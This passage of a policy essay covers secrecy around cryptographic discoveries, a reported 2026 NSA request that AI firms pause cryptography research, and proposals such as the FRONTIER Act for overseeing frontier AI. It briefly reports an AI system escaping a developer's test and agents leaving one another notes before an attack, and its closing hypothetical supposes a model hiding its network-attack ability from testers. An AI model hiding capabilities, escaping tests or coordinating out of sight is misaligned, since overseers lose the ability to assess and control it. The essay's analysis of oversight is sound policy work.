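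GCHQ's secrecy delayed civilian use by a few years at most, because outsiders made the same discoveries independently. It also disadvantaged GCHQ, because its mathematicians had no wider community to suggest applications. They do not seem to have thought of digital signatures, which today let a computer check that a software update is genuine. The secrecy may have kept a useful tool from foreign governments for a few years, but after 1977 it protected only the fact that GCHQ had been first.

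The other discovery was differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers. In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government adopted in 1977 for civilian use. DES scrambles a block of data in 16 rounds using fixed tables. To attack such a cipher, an analyst encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and counts the differences between the encrypted results. If some differences occur more often than chance predicts, the analyst can use them to work out parts of the key.

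IBM's designers worked out differential cryptanalysis in 1974 and chose the tables in DES to resist it. The NSA already knew the technique and persuaded them to keep it secret, since it worked against many other ciphers. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it in the late 1980s and noticed that DES resisted it suspiciously well. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained why in 1994.

This secret preserved a valuable American advantage against foreign ciphers for about sixteen years. DES users also benefited from the better tables without knowing the reason for them. But the secrecy hurt designers elsewhere. In 1987 engineers at the Japanese telephone company NTT published a cipher called FEAL, and Biham and Shamir found they could break its eight-round version with about two thousand chosen messages. DES also lost public trust because nobody could explain the odd tables and many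 people suspected that the NSA had hidden a way in.

Critics without access to secret information found the most important fault, which was that the key was too short. The NSA had convinced IBM that 56 bits was enough. That length allows about 72 quadrillion possible keys, and Diffie and Hellman estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

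### What AI companies found in 2026

In the 1970s the agencies knew more about cryptography than public researchers did, but in 2026 AI companies brought a discovery to the government. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that each company's researchers had independently discovered flaws in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics and are as old as the methods, so rewriting a program will not remove them. The remedy is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and is meant to withstand quantum computers as well. The companies wrote that their findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public.

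Three days earlier, the NSA, the national cyber director and the Homeland Security Department's cybersecurity agency had confirmed in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They did not consider this an "immediate and widespread threat". In its own advisory the same day, however, the NSA described the discoveries, together with the older worry about quantum computers, as "a significant threat", and told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up the switch immediately (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

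The accompanying guidance lists encryption methods that those operators should find and remove. *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that some of these methods secure websites, software or cryptocurrencies. The NSA had not approved any of the listed methods for these networks, and it did not say that anyone had broken or weakened them. It suggested longer keys, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet switch.

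Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, also confirmed the discovery on 3 December. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. He would not say which algorithms, and when asked why the details were secret, he said that was a question "for NSA". The Americans had told his agency about the discovery through classified channels, so his confirmation was not an independent finding, but it makes it less likely that the NSA had exaggerated a minor result.

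Some executives know more than the public. Matthew Prince runs Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic. He wrote that he had been briefed but could not share all the details, and he advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common kinds of public-key encryption, was affected. His advice may have been a hint or just caution.

A real weakness in a cipher can be harmless for now. Suppose the best known attack took 2¹²⁸ steps and a new one takes 2¹⁰⁰. The new attack is about 268 million times faster, and cryptographers would start replacing the cipher. But a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to complete the attack. Nobody has published the corresponding figures for the 2026 findings, so outsiders have to take the word "immediate" on trust.

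### The reported pause

*The New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to confine further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the NSA, according to Faisal's summary of the report, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). A few days later, two unnamed people told Reuters that Google had also paused such research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, dates Google's pause to November and, citing one source, Anthropic's to October.

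The same sources said the NSA has proposed rules to the companies. People in the AI industry would need clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the agency would see important findings first, and commercial users would find it harder to use AI to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

| Claim | Who supports it |
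|---|---|
| AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Anthropic and OpenAI, the NSA and the British agency, all on the record |
| The NSA asked for a pause | Unnamed sources in several news reports |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all paused | Two unnamed sources in Geo News; VandeHei found it unclear whether all did |
| A small team should coordinate further work with the NSA | Unnamed sources of *The New York Times*, relayed by Faisal |
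| The NSA has proposed clearances and a first look | Two unnamed sources in Geo News |
| Which algorithms are weak | Nobody, publicly |

The companies did not mention a pause in their joint statement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closest to acknowledging government control when he said on a podcast that the government rightly decides how such work is done and "who sees what when". His remark suggests officials have been making such decisions, but does not confirm that OpenAI stopped work.

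If Anthropic did pause in October, it did not stop publishing altogether. On 30 November the company released papers on lattices, the grid-like mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards. It may have finished the research before October, or the NSA may have objected only to work on older encryption.

The requested pause would go further than the 1981 review, which let researchers complete a project and publish it over the NSA's objection, on terms everyone could read. A pause prevents the discovery as well as the publication, and nobody outside has seen its terms. It is also easier to obtain, because cryptographers in 1981 worked at dozens of universities, while a few companies now own the most capable American models. Those companies need the government's goodwill, not least because the NSA reviews their unreleased models, so they are less free to refuse than Davida was.

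The small team might matter more than the pause, because working under NSA direction could give the government enough control over the team's results to classify them. The government normally cannot classify a company's own research. Adleman saw this risk in NSA funding, but here it would arise without a grant. Geo News reports that some non-American cryptographers fear losing access to their own work this way, much as Shamir briefly risked in 1987.

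### Months of silence, then an urgent warning

According to VandeHei, officials and companies had been discussing the problem privately since the summer, before the public warning in December. He reports that the companies told the NSA and CAISI of unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption.

Some delay was sensible. Experts had to check the mathematics before alarming banks and hospitals, and announcing that a weakness exists encourages others to look for it. Rumours also do harm. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes how speculation grew in late November after outside cryptographers announced a group to review such findings and promised a statement. People took the orderly process as a sign of disaster. After the NSA's warning, the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

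On 2 December the NSA told people what to do without naming any broken algorithm. The advice did not depend on any new invention, because NIST had published the replacement standards in August 2024. The NSA could have given this advice as soon as it was confident in the findings.

Until then, organisations were working to a slow timetable. An executive order of June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, until 2031 for digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish. Anthropic and OpenAI have now moved their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. If someone had warned organisations at the start of August, one that needs seven months for the change would have been more than halfway through by 2 December.

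Lost time matters more here than with most software flaws. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later. A bank that switches encryption next year protects its future messages, but not those a foreign intelligence service has already recorded. Each month of silence therefore added to the messages that adversaries might eventually read.

It is unclear who was responsible for the delay or how long it lasted. VandeHei writes that the NSA issued its warning sooner than the companies had expected. The companies say that they reported the weaknesses promptly and urged quick action. They are withholding the exact dates of discovery. Those dates might help a rival judge how hard the work was, but outsiders need them to judge the government's response. The NSA acted fast if the companies made the decisive finding only in October or November, but the silence is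 hard to defend if they made it in July.

### Theft, rediscovery and research that stops

VandeHei reports that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. This fear is reasonable, because a mathematical attack may fit into a few pages, which makes it far easier to steal than a model's weights, and the companies are largely responsible for their own security.

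A pause limits how many new results a spy could steal, but it doesn't protect the results the companies already have. They say they have restricted access to those and tightened security around their most capable models, which addresses theft more directly. A pause in California also cannot prevent a discovery in Beijing. One of Reuters' sources estimated Anthropic's loss at nearly two months, and noted that some estimates place Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Two companies found weaknesses separately, though they have not said whether they found the same ones. A handful of academics rediscovered GCHQ's secret within a few years, and a capable model may shorten that interval.

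*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes being careful about disclosure from slowing discovery. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor, won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for her work on the foundations of cryptography. She thinks researchers should hold back dangerous details while others assess them and prepare a fix, and she welcomes closer coordination between companies, security agencies and cryptographers. But people trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and she argues that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI cited this argument in their joint statement, which suggests some discomfort with the NSA's approach. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest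 in people trusting the field, but her argument does not depend on that interest.

The post-quantum standards strengthen her argument. The papers Anthropic published on 30 November describe a theoretical quantum attack on some lattice schemes. The outside reviewers found no practical break, because the attack would take more computation than known attacks. Anthropic still wrote that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", which NIST's main post-quantum standards rely on. The government is now pressing everyone to adopt those standards quickly. If it also stops the leading AI companies from testing them, Americans may learn of a serious flaw only after the switch, perhaps after someone has already exploited it.

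Altman's position is easier to defend for a specific attack than for a whole subject. A government may well be the right body to decide who sees a working method for reading other people's messages. But a first look would give the NSA time in which it could exploit a flaw before anyone repaired it, much as in its review of unreleased models. Its public warning is some evidence that it did not do so this time. The proposed rules, as reported, do not limit how long the NSA could have before others are told.

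### Disclosure with a deadline

Under coordinated disclosure, the customary practice in computer security, someone who finds a flaw tells the product's maker privately, agrees to wait while the maker fixes it, and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives makers 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes on such reports, gives them 45. The deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry and lets the finder warn the public if the maker does nothing.

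Researchers have used the same approach for cryptographic flaws that were difficult to repair. Early in 2017, a group led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that chips made by Infineon generated weak RSA keys. The group told the company in February, announced the problem in October and published the method about two weeks later. Estonia had to replace the keys on hundreds of thousands of identity cards. Eight months was much longer than the usual deadline, but everyone involved knew that the group would publish.

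Anthropic handled its lattice papers similarly, showing them privately to the review group and the government in November and publishing them before the end of the month. This was an easy case because the attack threatened no system in use, but it shows that outside experts can examine a sensitive AI discovery without clearances and then tell the public how serious it is.

The undisclosed weaknesses fit the custom less well. Infineon could correct its own chips, but no single company can repair an algorithm that thousands of products use, and some old devices will never switch to a replacement. Publishing a practical attack after 90 days would hurt people who had no chance to protect themselves. Still, the government and the companies could set separate dates for naming the affected algorithms and for publishing the attacks, and publicly explain any delay. Neither the NSA nor the companies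 have announced such dates, so the secrecy, and any pause, will last until someone decides to end it.

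## Proposals for civilian oversight with access to secrets

On 23 July 2026, while the White House was still writing its unpublished framework for testing AI models, six members of the House of Representatives, three from each party, proposed public rules for the companies that build those models. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the group. Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quotes another sponsor, Erin Houchin of Indiana, who called an AI system's recent escape from its developer's test the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

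The FRONTIER Act has not become law. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On 16 September, Trahan, Obernolte and eight other members urged House leaders to respond to recent "warning shots" (Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The next day, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The House does not appear to have voted on the FRONTIER Act since, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

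### What the FRONTIER Act would publish

The Commerce Department would lead, through a new Under Secretary for AI Security. The text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so a developer can tell whether the law applies without asking an intelligence agency. The duties grow with the company:

- Every frontier developer would publish a report with each new model, including the results of its assessments of catastrophic risk. It would tell the under secretary about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
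- Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework. An outside auditor would check every year that they followed it.
- Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending would also hire a verifier licensed by the under secretary. The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate, including for models it used only internally, and would report at least every six months. The company would have to publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

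The bill places most of the duty to publish on companies, which is its main protection against political interference. Moving the work to a civilian department would not make it public. CAISI is in the Commerce Department, and officials still stopped its reports on American models. Officials could not cancel a company's legal duty as easily, but they could weaken the scheme in other ways, since the Commerce Secretary would appoint the under secretary who licenses the verifiers.

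As in California, developers could redact passages on national-security grounds. But they would have to give the under secretary an unredacted copy, and federal and state attorneys general could challenge redactions in a verifier's report. The under secretary would then have 30 days to decide whether a redaction was justified. The bill exempts the verifiers' reports from Freedom of Information Act requests.

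The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on these subjects, and it sets no delayed start date for that ban. Developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks, and the department would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. California's requirements could therefore end months before the federal ones started.

### How it would treat classified findings

The bill mentions classified material only once, in its section on emergencies. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Within three days the Secretary would have to send the order and its basis to four congressional committees, in unclassified form as far as practicable, with a classified annex if necessary. The Secretary would publish final orders, with redactions. Provisional orders, which could last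 up to 45 days, would go to the committees but not to the public.

The bill would let a developer demand a hearing on a provisional order and see "all information on which the Secretary relied", with no exception for classified evidence. If the evidence came from an NSA test, the Secretary would have to show it to one of the developer's employees with a clearance, persuade the NSA to declassify it, or do without it. The bill also does not arrange clearances for the verifiers, so they might never see the government's best tests.

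Two other provisions would keep military uses largely out of public view. Like California's law, the bill excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. A developer that supplied a model confidentially for national-security reasons could send its report to the under secretary and delay publishing it until it released the model more widely, so the public would never see the report if no wider release followed.

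On the other hand, the bill would restrict secret interventions. Officials, including the president, could limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order, and a developer could sue over any other attempt. This might cover the rejections that VandeHei reported. It would work less well against export controls like those on Anthropic's models, because officials could cite a different reason, such as use by a foreign military. It would also do little if a company preferred to comply quietly.

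### Whether a civilian agency could do the work

Trahan argued in August that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan reported. An agency that people can question is more likely to hear about its mistakes. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who comes from the free-market side, took a similar position on the White House framework. He told Mitchell (2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*) that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works.

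The main argument against a civilian lead is that the expertise and the secrets are held outside civilian agencies. OpenAI's plan for a federal law, published in June, listed the government's unique assets as classified intelligence, expertise in computer security and weapons, and secure computers. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, agrees that these assets are real but warns that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to apply them to AI models do not exist in usable form. Khan adds that setting these up may be harder than gathering the intelligence.

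Clearances are the easier part of this problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a civilian body, has cleared staff who handle Restricted Data, and the TRAINS taskforce already connects CAISI with the NSA and the weapons laboratories. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would avoid much of the difficulty by putting compulsory tests of frontier AI in the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department is civilian but owns the nuclear laboratories, so it would bring weapons knowledge, though not the NSA's experience of breaking into networks.

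Skills are harder to move. CAISI lost two directors in 2026, and the best testers can earn far more at the companies they test. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a research centre under the Commerce Department that, unlike a normal government office, could recruit from the same pool as industry. Even a well-staffed centre would probably not get the NSA's hacking tools, but it might not need them if the NSA ran the part of a test that requires them and gave the civilian agency the result.

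### Different roles in two June proposals

The FRONTIER Act, a July bill, comes from the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes the draft as writing existing programmes into law and involving many agencies. The FRONTIER Act instead gives the central role to the new under secretary and does not mention CAISI. In June, the House Science Committee approved a separate Obernolte bill that would put CAISI into law, according to *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (Roll Call, 2026). If Congress passed both bills, it would still have to decide which body tests models and which one supervises the testers.

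OpenAI proposes making CAISI the chief examiner. Developers would have to submit their models to CAISI before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and a company could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan concludes that CAISI's staffing would limit how effective the requirement could be. CAISI would also develop its methods with the companies it measures. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act leaves routine assessment to private verifiers and gives the Commerce Secretary the power to stop a model.

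Khan doubts that private assessors are the best choice. She suggests that because there are only about five leading developers, the government might be able to assess them faster and more independently. A government examiner could also see classified material more easily. But a single instruction could silence it, as happened to CAISI, whereas several private verifiers with a legal duty to report would be harder to silence.

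### Separating the standard from the decision

Mingyan Liu proposed changes to the existing scheme on 9 October 2026 because Congress may take years to pass a law. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the NSA has both the authority and the expertise to catch a mistake.

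Liu would insert an assessor between the developer and the deciding agencies:

1. The NSA and its partner agencies would keep writing the classified benchmark and threshold.
2. A federally funded research centre, designated by the Defense Department, would assess the model independently.
3. Federal agencies with the necessary clearances would make the final decision using that assessment.

The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) explains that such centres depend on federal money but are run by contractors. Liu suggests four, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure buildings, working relationships with the agencies, and staff who evaluate software. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on fees from AI developers.

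That makes them independent of industry but not of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors. The NSA sponsors one of Liu's four, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. A centre that relied on the NSA for its budget might hesitate to tell the agency that its threshold was badly set. A centre sponsored by the Energy or Commerce Department would be a better check.

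Liu compares the arrangement to FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use. In FedRAMP, outside assessors examine a service and officials decide whether to authorise it. FedRAMP publishes its security requirements, so a company can read them before applying, whereas Liu's plan would keep the benchmark and the threshold classified. She also does not propose publishing the scores or the assessor's findings.

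Her second change would make more information public, though the partners' names could stay secret. The standards institute NIST would consult the NSA and the Homeland Security Department's cybersecurity agency, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. An electricity company, for example, could see whether it qualified for early access and, if not, what it lacked.

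### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a broader plan in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators into their laboratories. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his plan the government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

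The inside evaluators could catch problems long before a model was ready for the NSA's review. With access to OpenAI's records, they might have spotted the notes its agents left one another before the attack on Hugging Face.

Having inspectors on site does not guarantee effective oversight, however. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, and they were at Davis-Besse in Ohio during the years when leaking acid ate a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. By the time workers found the damage in March 2002, only a thin steel lining was left. AI evaluators would need the time and skill to interpret what they saw, and permission to report it.

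David Sacks, Trump's adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The worry is that a leading company will support rules it can easily afford in order to burden its competitors. Khan makes a similar point about OpenAI's plan, in which audits could impose a cost on any start-up that reaches the frontier. Spending thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act reduce this danger, because a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can pay an auditor. Sacks's objection also applies to the White House framework, which officials discussed in private with a handful of companies, whereas rivals and voters can at least read a public rule and object to it.

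Britain has proposed an international version. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), came after a year in which allies had lost access to American models without warning. A duty to disclose incidents would help those allies most if it covered government tests as well as company tests. But the G20 includes China and Russia, so members are likely to withhold anything that would help an attacker. Governments have also insisted on national-security exclusions in the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention. Britain does not appear to have published a draft of the compact.

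### Five older ways to check secret programmes

Governments already have several ways to let a few people examine a secret programme for everyone else. Their record is mixed.

The first is the classified annex, which gives officials the full findings while the public reads a summary and depends on whoever writes it. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies produced a secret estimate of Iraq's weapons and published a white paper based on it. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that the public version had dropped many caveats and obscured disagreements between agencies. Before publishing a summary of an AI test, an agency could ask an outsider with a security clearance to confirm that the summary matched the full result.

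Panels of outsiders with security clearances can examine secret programmes and report problems to the public. The Drell panel told the public about faults in nuclear warheads without revealing their designs. After Edward Snowden leaked NSA files in 2013, President Obama gave five outsiders, including three legal scholars, access to the secret programme that collected Americans' telephone records in bulk. In December 2013 they reported that the programme had not been essential to preventing attacks, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Both panels began work only after the press had exposed a problem.

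A standing board could act without waiting for a leak. In November, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a proposal for one. The government had a similar board for computer security until January 2025, when the Homeland Security Department dismissed its members while they were investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. A board set up by statute would be harder to disband.

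Inspectors general work inside a department, can normally read its classified files, and report to both Congress and the department's head. In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to a secret court for permission to monitor a former Trump campaign adviser. The court had approved all four applications after hearing only the government's side. After the inspector general's report, the court ordered the FBI to explain how it would prevent such errors. An inspector general could similarly check whether the NSA had applied its threshold consistently. But presidents can remove inspectors general, and Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025.

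Reports to Congress help only if legislators can understand them. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller received a briefing on the NSA's wiretapping without warrants, but he could not discuss it with his staff. He wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not fully evaluate the programme. The programme continued, and the public learned of it from *The New York Times* in December 2005. A committee that received a classified annex about an AI model would need at least one technical adviser with a security clearance.

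Automatic declassification dates end secrecy without anyone having to ask. The first large American deadline, on 31 December 2006, declassified hundreds of millions of pages that were at least 25 years old. Three years later, Obama found that more than 400 million pages still needed processing before the public could read them. AI test results would be easier to release because they are recent, digital and few. But a fixed date may suit them badly because a model can be obsolete within a year. The rule could instead require the findings to be released a set time after the developer withdraws the model, unless a named official gives a written reason for delay.

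### One finding, two routes

A hypothetical case shows what difference the proposals would make. A developer is preparing to release a model that failed at nearly every network attack in the company's own tests. NSA testers train a copy of the model on a few dozen worked solutions, and it then completes most of the attacks, including kinds that the solutions did not cover. The testers conclude that the model already had the ability and had hidden it, since so few examples could hardly have taught it so much.

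The closed route follows what outsiders know of how Executive Order 14409 works. The mixed route assumes that the FRONTIER Act is in force and that the NSA still runs its own secret tests. It also needs two rules that the bill lacks. The NSA must give the developer, its verifier and the under secretary an unclassified statement of the finding within three days, and the under secretary must warn other developers within 14 days. Day 0 is the day of discovery.

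| Who | Closed route | Mixed route |
|---|---|---|
| NSA testers | Everything, on day 0 | Everything, on day 0 |
| Developer's staff with clearances | The score, probably within days, and the method if the NSA shares it | The finding by day 3, and the secret tasks if they need them |
| Engineers who trained the model but lack clearances | Perhaps only that the model passed the threshold | The finding and the general method by day 3 |
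| Commerce Department | Whatever the NSA chooses to share | The finding by day 3, the verifier's report by about day 10, the developer's response by about day 31 |
| Congress | Nothing, unless an agency or the company reports it | The order and its basis within three days of any emergency order, otherwise the published reports |
| Other developers | The assessment, if the NSA considers it appropriate | A warning by day 14 |
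| Outside researchers and the public | Possibly nothing for ten years or more | A redacted account when the model is released, or within about seven months |

The closed route could also mislead people, because the developer might publish its own low scores without being allowed to mention the classified result. A hospital or a bank would then assume the model was harmless. The FRONTIER Act would forbid a developer from knowingly giving a false impression in its report on a new model. The developer could redact the details of the hidden ability, but readers would see that it had removed something and why.

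Without the two added rules, the FRONTIER Act would work more slowly. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers a model that deceives its own developer, but leaves out deception during a test designed to provoke it. The company's lawyers could argue that the NSA's test was of that kind, so no 72-hour report was due. If the verifier had earlier found the safeguards adequate, it would still have to correct that finding within seven days of realising the finding was wrong. But the bill does not require anyone to publish the correction before the next regular report, or to send it to other companies.

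According to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026), Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add language on containing models. The same amendment could extend the definition of an incident to include hidden abilities, regardless of how testers found them.

The mixed route has drawbacks. More people would know within days that the model was worth stealing, so the developer would have to tighten its security before the warning went out. A published description of the method might also end up in training data, and later models could learn to recognise the test. That is a good reason to keep the details among developers and testers for a time, but a confidentiality agreement would be enough. A rival's engineer who received the warning on day 14 could run the same check on a model still in training, whereas on the closed route that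 model might be on sale before anyone checked it.
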